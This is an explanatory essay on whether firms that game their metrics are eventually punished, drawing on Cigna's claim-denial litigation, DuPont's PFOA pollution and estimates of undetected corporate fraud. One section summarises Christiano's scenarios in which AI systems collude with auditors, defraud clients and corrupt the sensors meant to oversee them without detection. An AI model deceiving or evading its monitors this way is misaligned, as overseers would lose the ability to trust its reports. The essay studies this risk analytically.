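# Whether delayed exposure eventually penalizes firms that game their metrics

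## What does it mean to say that firms which game their metrics are punished in the end?

Companies depend on measured results such as profit, market share, user engagement, complaints closed and tests passed. A company can sometimes raise these figures in ways that hurt its customers or the public, and it may gain on more careful competitors for a while. Many economists, lawyers and writers on technology argue that the gain does not last, because courts, regulators and the public eventually punish the company. Whether they are right depends on how long the harm stays hidden, how large the penalty is when it comes, and what has happened to the careful competitors in the meantime.

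### A health insurer and its claims

The American health insurer Cigna uses an algorithm called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to compare the treatments that doctors bill for with pre-set criteria. ProPublica reported that Cigna's own doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about a hundred hours in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. One doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to the same reporting, cited in Courthouse News. In the third amended complaint in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (2024), patients allege that the doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file, and so evaded an individual review that the law requires.

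Cigna disputes this. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company's lawyers called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

Suppose the patients are right. Then the claims department handles each claim faster and at lower cost, and the firm spends less on treatment. Every figure a manager or shareholder would use to judge the department improves, and refusing a valid claim improves these figures as much as refusing an invalid one. This is metric gaming, which means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the score stands for. It need not be illegal or intentional. An executive who sees only processing times and costs may sincerely believe that the department has become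 more efficient. The patient's unpaid bill is a concealed harm, meaning damage that the firm's own measures do not show to customers, investors or regulators.

This kind of concealment requires no cover-up. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the lead plaintiff, had an ultrasound in August 2022 because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Two months later she received a letter saying the scan was not medically necessary, which left her with a $198 bill. Yet Cigna told Healthcare Finance News that ultrasounds typically do not go through PxDx, and a judge later dismissed claims by three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, the algorithm had never evaluated. A patient who is refused coverage can't easily tell which process produced the decision. She sees only her own refusal and a modest bill, and the evidence of any wider pattern would be in the company's records.

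PxDx is crude compared with a modern AI model, but the way it is used is close to AI delegation, where an AI system makes or prepares decisions that people used to make, with little human review.

### The selection argument

The selection argument gives a reason to expect less careful insurers to outgrow careful ones. If careful insurers reliably grew faster, the conduct of one less careful insurer would matter less.

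1. Investors, customers and regulators cannot directly observe most of what they care about, such as whether an insurer pays what it owes. They judge rival firms on measured results.
2. Some failures worsen the measured result and others improve it. A claim that an insurer wrongly pays appears in its accounts as a cost, and a claim that it wrongly refuses appears as a saving.
3. Managers hunt down the failures that worsen the result. The failures that improve it look like good work, so managers keep them, pay bonuses for them and find competitors copying them.
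4. A cautious firm pays for extra review and then pays the valid claims that the review turns up. Both count as expenses, and the firm loses customers or capital to its rivals.
5. After enough rounds of this, firms whose errors flatter their figures make up a growing share of the market's leaders.

Two hypothetical insurers each collect $100 million in premiums and owe $85 million in valid claims. The careful one pays all of its valid claims, spends $8 million on review and keeps $7 million. Its rival spends $3 million on review, wrongly refuses $5 million of the valid claims, pays the other $80 million and keeps $17 million. The rival can cut its premiums by 3 percent to draw customers away and still report the higher profit. Selection here means that some firms grow and others exit according to their measured results, whatever anyone intends.

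The best-known AI version of the argument is the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Some goals, such as reducing reported crimes, are easy to measure over a short period, while others, such as preventing crime, are hard to measure. Trial and error works well on the first kind and badly on the second, and machine learning widens the gap because it lets an organization try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best. In Christiano's account, corporate profit gradually stops tracking value to consumers, until pursuing it "mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".

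In this story, regulators succeed for a time as people notice problems, improve the measures and add restrictions. These fixes stop working once the economy becomes too complex for people to reason about, because oversight then also has to rely on trial and error against an easily measured target. States that sharply slow these changes fall behind economically and militarily. Police forces come to treat reports of harm as another measure to improve, so they hide their own failures and suppress complaints that might have alerted outsiders.

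In a later scenario, Christiano assumes that society is far more competent, but that AI is somewhat harder to align than he actually expects. An automated factory colludes with its auditors and reports strong quarterly results with no revenue behind them. An AI financial adviser puts clients into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators shut down. People then do everything that someone who believes in eventual punishment could ask. They penalize AI systems whenever a later audit corrects the figures, audit the auditors, install hundreds of extra cameras, and make sure somebody pays for any damage done by drones. The systems learn to avoid whatever leads to a report of trouble. This keeps them from causing trouble only as long as the sensors are sound, and by then machines build the sensors too. The machines eventually corrupt the sensors without any report showing it.

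The 2019 essay assumes that private interests capture the regulators and oversight decays. In the later scenario, audits stay strict and regulators stay diligent, and the only assumption is that sensors miss whatever people didn't think to measure. This scenario is more troubling for anyone who relies on punishment, because punishing every exposed harm still leaves an advantage to whoever causes harm that nobody can expose.

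Readers of the 2019 essay have raised three objections. The first is that people try a new tool on everything and quickly notice where it fails. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimization problems in the 1940s, used it to plan his own diet, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts settled for common sense. The second objection is that by the end of the 2010s machine learning was in wide use without any clear sign of the predicted slide, so those who predict it should say when signs of it should appear. The third is that machine learning does not only favor problems where results are easy to measure. It also favors problems with massive datasets, for instance, and the essay does not explain why the bias toward measurement is the one to worry about.

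In the vinegar story, Dantzig would have suffered from the error himself, but he saw the proposed diet before eating it and could refuse. At an insurer, managers see the output instead, and to them it looks like a saving. The complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Concealed harm leaves little evidence by definition, but an argument that can be supported by a lack of evidence deserves some suspicion. One reason to give measurement more weight than the other dimensions is that a court or a regulator also has to measure a harm before it can set a penalty.

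### The reply and its four channels

The reply to the selection argument is that gaming is profitable at first but doesn't stay profitable. It relies on four channels of punishment. Injured people sue and collect damages. Regulators impose fines or withdraw licenses. Customers, employees and lenders come to trust the firm less, and the business, credit or share value it loses as a result, apart from fines and damages, is its reputational loss. The fourth channel is market correction, in which a product that fails its users loses sales to one that works, even without lawsuits or press coverage. Executives who foresee these consequences will behave better from the start, an effect called deterrence.

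Serious defenders of the reply admit that each channel has well-known gaps, but they argue that the gaps are in different places. Shapira and Zingales give two examples in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026): private litigation can still reach a polluter whose regulators are captured, and reputational damage can come at once where litigation is slow. If each of the four channels misses half of all cases, and they miss independently, only one case in sixteen escapes all four. If the same circumstances defeat all four, half of the cases escape. Shapira and Zingales doubt that the channels fail independently, and their study of DuPont's decades of chemical pollution describes litigation, regulation and reputation failing together.

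*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most persuasive version of the reply for AI. Its evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads the industry on safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its license and headed for closure. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference in fortunes. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan says more generally that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". The journalist Derek Thompson restates the view's historical claim that new technologies normally pass through a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up.

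A handful of companies in one industry is a small sample, and the industry is a favorable case, since car crashes happen in public and the carmaker is easy to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok has pushed them to neglect it further, and neither the market nor regulators have done much about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation for the contrast is that harm is harder to attribute to the algorithms. Researchers still disagree about which social harms the algorithms cause, so the companies suffer no immediate reputational damage.

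### What economists think, and what the safety report answers

Not all experts share the confidence behind the reply. Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 survey that asked leading financial economists whether profit maximization creates significant negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Forty-seven percent said no and 30 percent said yes.

The Kent Clark Center's poll asked about companies that maximize shareholder value and about externalities "for workers and communities", but it did not ask whether penalties deter, so its figures support less than they seem to. The economists' comments show that the same vote can reflect different beliefs. Douglas Diamond of Chicago Booth wrote that corporate reputation and shareholder governance suffice. Stefan Nagel, also at Booth, saw no reason why firms should take externalities into account unless something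 like regulation gives them an incentive. Gregor Matvos of Northwestern thought a profit-maximizing company would pollute under poor regulation but not under effective regulation, so his answer depends on whether regulation is effective, which is the question in dispute.

A broader panel of leading American economists from all fields leaned the other way when the Kent Clark Center put the same statement to them in late 2019. Of these, 18 agreed, 12 were uncertain and 7 disagreed. Richard Schmalensee of MIT, who disagreed, replied that maximizing value over the long run requires a firm to avoid the consequences of harming workers or communities. Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, made the selection argument in a comment that Chicago Booth reprinted. He said that cutting wages or polluting can raise shareholder value at considerable social cost, and that competition "will not necessarily drive them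 out".

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, side with Acemoglu in the case of AI. They write that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They also say it is uncertain whether existing liability law is suitable, because responsibility may lie with the developer of the model, the builder of the application, the company that deploys it or the user. These points describe incentives and don't establish how often harms are diffuse or delayed.

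One of the 272 specialists whose judgments were collected in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted that competition will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. It is more telling that little of this concern reaches investors, who cannot mark down a company for a danger they have not heard of. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the same experts' ratings with the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. The experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, but no company acknowledged it.

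### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that firms which game their metrics "are punished in the end" are making three claims. The first is that the firms are exposed, meaning that outsiders with the power to act learn of the harm. The second is that the penalty exceeds the gain. The third, which may only be implied, is that the penalty comes in time to change who leads the market. An exposed firm can pay a fine far smaller than its profit from the practice. It can also pay a ruinous sum ten years after its careful rivals closed, which may satisfy a sense of justice but doesn't help those rivals.

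The break-even probability is the chance of being caught and punished at which a firm no longer profits from gaming its metrics. If gaming brings in $10 million and the penalty would cost $50 million, that probability is 20 percent, before allowing for any delay in the penalty.

The delay consists of a detection lag, from the start of the harm to its exposure, and a sanction lag, from exposure to the payment of a fine, damages or a settlement. In Cigna's case, ProPublica reported in 2023 on refusals made in 2022, so the detection lag was at least several months, and longer if the practice began earlier. Patients sued the same year. In March 2025 a judge let part of the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. In August 2026 both sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' joint stipulation in *Kisting-Leung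 v. Cigna* (2026). By then the sanction lag had passed three years with no judgment, and there will be no sanction if Cigna wins.

The length of these lags matters differently for deterrence and for selection. An executive who knows about the harm and expects a heavy penalty may hold back even if the penalty is years away. But metric gaming is often unintended, and the threat of a penalty won't deter an executive who believes the claims department has become efficient. Only the penalty itself can then correct the firm, and until it arrives the firm keeps growing at its rivals' expense.

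The claim that gaming is eventually exposed is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers can study only the cases that somebody exposed. A list of corporate scandals leaves out the firms that were never caught, so it can't show how often gaming comes to light. Statisticians call this kind of distortion survivorship, which arises when only the firms or cases that lasted, or were caught, can be counted.

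## When does a penalty that arrives late still deter?

For executives who know or suspect that a practice does harm, a threatened penalty is a cost they may never have to pay, and would pay only years later if they did. How large must the penalty be to deter them?

The standard answer starts with the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offense when he expects more from it than from spending the same time and money in some other way. Offenders need not have different motives from other people, since different benefits and costs are enough to explain what they do. Carried over to a firm that games its metrics, the idea gives a simple condition. Gaming pays as long as

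B > p(L + R)

where B is the gain, p is the chance of being caught and punished, L is the legal penalty and R is the reputational loss. The break-even probability is therefore B divided by L + R.

The condition treats the firm as risk-neutral, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. That fairly describes shareholders who own small pieces of many companies. Becker shows that only the product of the probability and the penalty matters to a risk-neutral offender. A government could dismiss half its inspectors, catch half as many offenders, double the fines and deter just as well for less money. Becker thinks this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so harshly and caught so few. But he notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

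Becker's formula has no dates in it. Firms prefer money now to money later, because they can invest it in the meantime. A firm that earns a return of r a year values a payment due in T years at 1/(1 + r)^T of its face value, so for a penalty T years away the condition becomes

B > p(L + R) / (1 + r)^T

where B is now the value, at the start, of all the gains the firm expects to collect before somebody stops it.

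### Eight years of undetected gaming

The hypothetical careless insurer in the selection argument kept $10 million a year more than its careful rival. Suppose that this goes on for eight years, that the insurer counts each gain at the end of the year, and that it discounts at 10 percent. In the eighth year there is a one-third chance that outsiders find out and make it pay. (One third is about the share of fraud at large American companies that comes to light, on one estimate.)

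Discounted to their value at the start, the insurer's eight annual gains of $10 million are worth $53 million. A dollar of penalty in year eight is worth 47 cents at the start, and the insurer has only a one-third chance of paying it. To deter the insurer, the penalty must therefore exceed about $343 million, or 4.3 times the $80 million gained. If the one-third chance of exposure had come after a single year, a penalty of $30 million would have been enough, or three times the $10 million gained.

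The factor of three comes entirely from the chance of escape. The delay accounts for the rest, because by year eight the insurer has reinvested its early gains and turned $80 million into $114 million. Seen from the start, a penalty of $160 million costs the insurer an expected $25 million, less than half of what the gaming is worth, though a judge who looks only at the $80 million may think the penalty is severe.

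Both lags raise the penalty needed to deter. During the detection lag, the insurer keeps collecting, so each extra year increases its gain and delays the penalty. During the sanction lag, the gaming has presumably stopped, but the penalty loses about 9 percent of its value each year. If litigation lasts five years after exposure, the penalty has to reach $552 million.

With these numbers, delay matters less than the chance of escape unless the lag is very long. Delay alone would triple the required penalty only if the gaming went undetected for about 21 years, though lags that long do occur.

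### DuPont's decision in 1984

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and landfills, from which it leached into drinking wells. Later lawsuits forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales use to reconstruct what the company knew and when.

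By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that the chemical had caused eye and nostril defects in rat fetuses. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbors. It later had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and in 1984 it learned that some samples contained PFOA.

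In May 1984 the heads of nine DuPont business units met with the chief toxicologist and with legal and scientific staff. DuPont could keep using PFOA as before, keep using it but burn the waste in an incinerator, or stop using it, which would put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. An earlier version of the study by Shapira and Zingales quotes the memo of the meeting. The memo's writer expected the legal and medical departments to favor "total elimination" and thought the deciding issue was "one of corporate image and of corporate liability". The managers chose to carry on without the incinerator, and DuPont more than doubled production.

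The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6 percent, which is their 1984 risk-free interest rate of 9.8 percent minus expected inflation of 4.2 percent. If the running costs continued forever, the total would be $18.8 million ($1 million + $1 million / 0.056). If they ended in 2013, when DuPont gave up PFOA, the total would be about $15 million.

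An independent panel of scientists later linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Shapira and Zingales apply the low end of the panel's figures to the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. For each year of exposure, this gives 21 extra cases of kidney cancer, 140 of thyroid disease and about one of testicular cancer. They value a lost life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars and leave out environmental damage and the suffering of survivors. They estimate a social cost of $369 million, nearly twenty times the cost of burning the waste.

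Whether the incinerator would have saved DuPont more than it cost depends on the penalties. Shapira and Zingales assume that the managers foresaw exactly what the company would pay, and they discount each payment to 1984 at 9.8 percent. The amounts below are theirs, and the last column follows from that rate.

| Payment | Year | Amount ($ million) | Worth in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine from West Virginia's environmental regulator | 1997 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
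| Settlement of the class action over drinking water | 2005 | 107 | 15.0 |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | 350 | 49.1 |
| Settlement with the federal regulator | 2005 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | 2017 | 670 | 30.6 |
| Total | | 1,144 | 97 |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Dividing the incinerator's $18.8 million cost by $100 million gives a break-even probability of 19 percent, ignoring reputational loss. If the managers thought the chance of being caught and punished was lower than that, polluting was the better choice for shareholders, even if the managers had known exactly how large the bill would be, at more than $1 billion.

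Two thirds of the $100 million comes from the 2005 payments, although the largest single payment came in 2017. Shapira and Zingales therefore overstate the deterrent effect of a late penalty when they sometimes shorten their result to say that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 is equivalent to $100 million in 1984. A single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 41 percent.

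The break-even probability also depends on the interest rate. Shapira and Zingales discount at a short-term rate, but they note in an appendix that the ten-year rate at the time of the meeting was 13.5 percent, which seems a better match for payments decades away. At that rate, the present value of the penalties falls to $43 million and that of the incinerator's cost to about $12 million, so the break-even probability rises from 19 to 27 percent. The 19 percent figure is therefore rough, and the short-term rate probably makes it understate how profitable polluting was.

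Earlier payment would have changed the picture. If DuPont had paid every sum ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the break-even probability would have been 7.4 percent. Moving the payments forward by twenty years gives about $649 million and 2.9 percent. (Shapira and Zingales print $746 million and 2.5 percent for this case, but their own rate does not produce those figures.)

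Some of this delay came after exposure. If DuPont had paid everything in 2001, the year it settled the first lawsuit, the penalties would have been worth $233 million, and the break-even probability would have been 8 percent. During that delay, the company filed many motions and appeals. It and West Virginia's regulator also appointed a team that raised the acceptable level of PFOA in drinking water from 1 part per billion to 150, so what had been a serious violation was no longer a violation. The head of the team destroyed her notes. The official who had signed the regulator's agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

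### How likely was exposure?

No document records what chance of exposure the managers expected in 1984. Shapira and Zingales infer that it was below 19 percent, partly from the series of accidents that led to the penalties.

The story came out because of the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. They found their lawyer, Robert Bilott, through his grandmother, who lived nearby and with whom he had spent his summers as a boy. Bilott normally defended chemical companies and knew how to spot a passing reference to an obscure chemical among tens of thousands of documents. His large firm paid him a salary through almost twenty years of litigation that few plaintiffs' lawyers could have financed.

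Bilott then had luck with the evidence. DuPont had held workshops to teach its staff how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, but its lawyers did not yet realize that private emails sent through work accounts stayed on the company's servers. One of them had written candidly in such emails about the danger and the company's wish to save money.

A timely change in the law also helped the plaintiffs. In 1999 West Virginia's highest court began to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring if a company had negligently exposed them to a hazardous substance, even if they were not yet ill. Without that ruling the class action could not have gone ahead. A similar case against 3M stalled in Minnesota, where the courts did not recognize such claims.

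Instead of sending everyone a small check, Bilott's team used $70 million from the class settlement to offer $400 to each resident who gave blood and answered questions. About 65,000 people took part, and the panel of scientists used the resulting study to connect PFOA with the six diseases. Those findings led to the $670 million settlement.

The chance that all four of these events would happen understates DuPont's risk of being caught. That chance would be about 6 percent if each event had an even chance and they were independent, but any outcome seems improbable if one multiplies together enough of the steps that led to it, and DuPont could also have been caught by other routes. A 3M employee took concerns about the chemical to the regulator, and 3M publicly announced that it would phase out PFOA, which is how Bilott first heard of the chemical. The four events also weren't independent,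 since Bilott's skill played a part in several of them. And some of them increased the size of the penalty more than the chance of exposure. Without the emails or the blood tests, DuPont might still have faced a penalty, but a much smaller one.

Regulatory records from the period give firmer evidence. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using chemicals already on the market, including PFOA. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not require tests of such a chemical or restrict it without evidence of a substantial risk, and it relied mainly on the companies for that evidence. They had to report any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents such a risk, as EPA (2005) explained in a memorandum on its settlement with DuPont over eight alleged violations of the act.

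Companies had complained that "very high monetary penalties" discouraged them from reviewing old studies and reporting what they found. In response, the agency offered a one-time amnesty in 1991 to companies that audited their files (EPA 1991). They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Shapira and Zingales take the count from *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson 2004). The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total since 1977 at over 20,000, so this one amnesty may have produced about half of all such reports.

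In 1984, most of the information that companies should have reported was probably still in their files. The reduced penalty gave companies good reason to send in doubtful studies too, so the 11,000 reports overstate the number of hidden dangers. The amnesty was also limited in what it revealed. A DuPont vice president signed an agreement with EPA to enroll the company, but people living around the plant learned about PFOA only a decade later.

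The companies' complaint to EPA also shows why a legislature can't simply make up for a late and uncertain penalty with a larger one. A larger penalty gives a firm more reason to hide the evidence, or never to produce it. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA exposure, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994 the company numbered the copies of a memo to executives on the chemical's effects, then collected them for shredding. Suppose the threat of a $343 million penalty leads the insurer to hide its refusals more carefully, so that its chance of being caught falls from one third to one fifth. To deter it as much as before, the penalty would have to be $572 million, which would give the insurer even more reason to hide its refusals.

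### What a single case can show

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company with a reputation for long-term thinking and could easily have afforded the incinerator. Under the usual theories, such a firm is among the least likely to do serious harm, so if deterrence failed there, the theories have a gap. Studying such a case is a sound way to find out how deterrence can fail, but it can't show how often it does, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim that it can.

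Some of the assumptions behind this conclusion favor it. The analysis assumes that managers in 1984 foresaw both the size and the dates of the penalties, but nobody could have known then that the largest payment was 33 years away. A manager who expected to pay the same sums twenty years sooner would have gone ahead only if they thought the chance of punishment was below 3 percent, and it is less clear that the managers were that confident.

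The calculation assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont the entire penalty, but the plant had been releasing PFOA since 1951, and people could have sued over the earlier releases anyway. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the penalty, the break-even probability would have been 38 percent.

A more serious doubt is whether the managers made any such calculation. At a trial in 2017, DuPont argued that it had rejected the incinerator because burning PFOA might release a different toxic chemical. Shapira and Zingales respond by citing documents from the time that gave cost as a reason and included plans to prevent such a release. But they also report that the memo of the 1984 meeting recorded "a consensus" that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard" at low levels of long-term exposure. The memo left out key facts about PFOA, and knowledge inside the company was scattered.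 DuPont's warning that PFOA might become its "biggest tort issue" dates from 1992, eight years after the decision.

Perhaps the managers weighed the risk and took it, or perhaps they believed an incomplete memo, like the executive who sincerely thinks the claims department has become more efficient. The study shows that polluting would have been profitable even for someone who knew everything. If the managers did not know, a larger or faster penalty would have changed their decision only by making someone at DuPont investigate more carefully beforehand. The refusal to fund a study in 1991 suggests that the threat of lawsuits instead discouraged investigation.

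### Charging interest for the delay

A court can make up for delay by adding interest. Prejudgment interest is interest on damages for the time between the injury and the judgment. Knoll and Colon, in *The Calculation of Prejudgment Interest* (2005), treat it as the price of a forced loan. A company that injures someone and doesn't pay at once has in effect borrowed the money from its victim, so it should pay the rate at which it borrows from other lenders without collateral. With yearly compounding, damages of J grow after T years to

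J(1 + r)^T

Discounting divides the payment by (1 + r)^T. If interest accrues at the same rate, it multiplies the payment by the same factor, so the delay doesn't change the payment's present value.

In the insurer's case, a court could set damages at $240 million, three times the gains, and add 10 percent interest on each year's share from the date of the gain. The total would be $343 million, the amount deterrence requires. The insurer would also gain nothing by delaying the proceedings.

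The interest on a delayed award can be large. The supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany in 1978, and in 1992 an American appeals court awarded $65 million in damages and $148 million in interest. Knoll and Colon calculate that an interest rate one percentage point higher would have added $20 million.

In practice, courts rarely award enough interest to offset the whole benefit of delay. Shapira and Zingales report that most courts award simple interest, which is calculated on the original sum only. Over eight years this makes little difference, but over 33 years at 9.8 percent, a dollar grows to $4.23 with simple interest and almost $22 with compound interest. Interest at a firm's borrowing rate also falls short when the firm earns more on its money than it pays to borrow. If the insurer borrows at 6 percent and earns 10 percent, interest at its borrowing rate raises the $240 million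 to only $297 million, and gaming is still profitable.

The date from which interest accrues matters most when harm is concealed. Knoll and Colon find that some jurisdictions count interest from the date of the harm and others only from the date of the lawsuit. Under the Texas Finance Code's *Accrual of Prejudgment Interest*, interest starts when someone files suit or 180 days after the defendant receives written notice of a claim, whichever is earlier. Such a rule charges a firm interest for the sanction lag but not for the detection lag. An insurer in Texas whose victims notice nothing for eight years would owe no interest for those years. Under the Ohio rule that applied to the test cases against DuPont, plaintiffs instead had to show that they had wanted to settle all along and that DuPont had never considered it, which a defendant can nearly always dispute.

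Shapira and Zingales want courts to award interest more readily, to compound it and to set it at the company's cost of debt. For lags of a few years this seems practical. For a lag like DuPont's it leads to enormous figures. To weigh as much in 1984 as $670 million paid on the spot, the settlement of 2017 would have had to be about $14.7 billion. A company facing a bill of that size might not be able to pay it, and might hand its cash to shareholders before a court could reach it. Shapira and Zingales therefore suggest that judges restrict dividends and share buybacks while a case is pending. (DuPont moved its PFOA business into a separate company in 2015, two years before the settlement.)

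Even perfect interest does not offset the chance that a firm escapes the penalty. Knoll and Colon separate the risk that a defendant goes bankrupt, which the interest rate should cover, from the risk that a valid claim fails in court, which it should not. Economists have long proposed correcting for the second risk by dividing the damages by the probability that a valid claim succeeds, but courts do not do this. For the insurer, that division would produce the factor of three, which is by far the larger part of the required penalty and would also have to cover cases that nobody discovers. Juries can award punitive damages for this purpose, but Shapira and Zingales note that juries tend to look at the defendant's wealth instead. In the trials against DuPont, the plaintiffs' only expert witness on the size of the penalty testified mainly about how much money the company made per minute.

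### Managers who have left

Also, the company pays the interest, while particular people decide to pollute or to refuse a claim. In 1984, DuPont's executives held options on about 1.5 million shares, and most of the board had a bonus plan tied to earnings, so the cost of an incinerator would have hurt them financially at once.

Economists often reply that managers have careers to protect. Shapira and Zingales tested this by following the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. By the time the press began to cover PFOA seriously in 2003, nineteen had died or retired from professional life, and news coverage did not connect any of the other ten with the affair. They also searched for the executives who had written or received the internal documents, and found that reporters had named only one in connection with the affair, the former chief medical officer, Bruce Karrh. The business managers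 had overruled his side of the company, which had been more cautious.

Later chief executives did well too. Richard Heckert, who was vice chairman in 1984 and ran DuPont from 1986 to 1989, was praised in his obituary for ending the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chad Holliday led the company for most of the 2000s, during the lawsuits, and wrote a well-received book on sustainable business. He later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, both of which cited his commitment to sustainability.

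The board members' careers show how weak the threat to a career becomes over two decades. A 55-year-old manager who expects a practice to stay hidden for twenty years can assume they will have retired before it is exposed, and neither a larger fine nor compound interest on it will change what that manager personally stands to lose. The board members' careers are weak evidence about guilt, because no document shows that the board took part in the 1984 decision.

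## How long does concealed harm stay hidden, and how much is never found?

A manager who hopes to retire before a harmful practice is discovered would want to know how long such practices usually stay hidden and how many are never found. The number never found looks impossible to count, because there is no record of undiscovered frauds.

Suppose that 3 percent of large companies are committing frauds this year that will later come to light. If investigators catch every fraud, those companies are the only offenders. If investigators catch one in ten, 30 percent of companies are cheating, and the public record looks exactly the same. In symbols, with F for a company committing fraud,

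Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) / Pr(caught | F)

Researchers can estimate the total number of frauds by dividing the number detected by the detection likelihood, which is the share of frauds that come to light. The number detected is on record, but the detection likelihood has to be estimated. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it from an event that suddenly made detection much more likely at some companies than at others.

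### What Arthur Andersen's collapse uncovered

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, Andersen collapsed and its other clients had to hire new auditors. Those auditors had good reason to fear taking on another Enron, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched the same companies for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies had started cheating before anyone could foresee the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

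The comparison covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, each with assets of more than $750 million. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, dividing the rate of exposure at the other companies by the rate at the former clients gives the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times. Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct, one of them based on enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The case counts below follow from their totals and ratios.

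| Measure of misconduct | Cases at 353 former Andersen clients | Cases at 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, clerical errors aside | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds, from shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

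The paper's best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the frauds detected by auditors with the corrected accounts, because a new auditor is well placed to notice false figures. A new auditor is much less likely to notice a secret price-fixing agreement, which can also count as securities fraud if a company hides it from shareholders, as shareholders accused the auction house Sotheby's of doing.

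In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 percent of large listed American companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, puts the total at 10 percent of these companies in a given year, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 14 percent. This total includes frauds continuing from earlier years. The frauds are alleged because companies settle these cases before a court can rule on intent.

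Dyck and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound, because the scrutiny surely missed some fraud at Andersen's former clients. If it exposed only 80 percent of it, the normal likelihood of detection would be 0.27, and about 13 percent of companies would be committing fraud. Companies that had never used Andersen also attracted more attention than usual after Enron, which also makes the estimate too low.

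The assumption that fraud had been equally common in both groups would also be wrong if Andersen's clients had been cheating more all along. If they had cheated 20 percent more often, the detection likelihood would be 0.40 and the share of companies committing fraud 8.5 percent. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, before the scandal, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, and found that corrected accounts and SEC cases were about equally common in both groups. Shareholder lawsuits were still more common at Andersen's former clients, with a ratio of 0.63, but there were so few that the difference could be due to chance.

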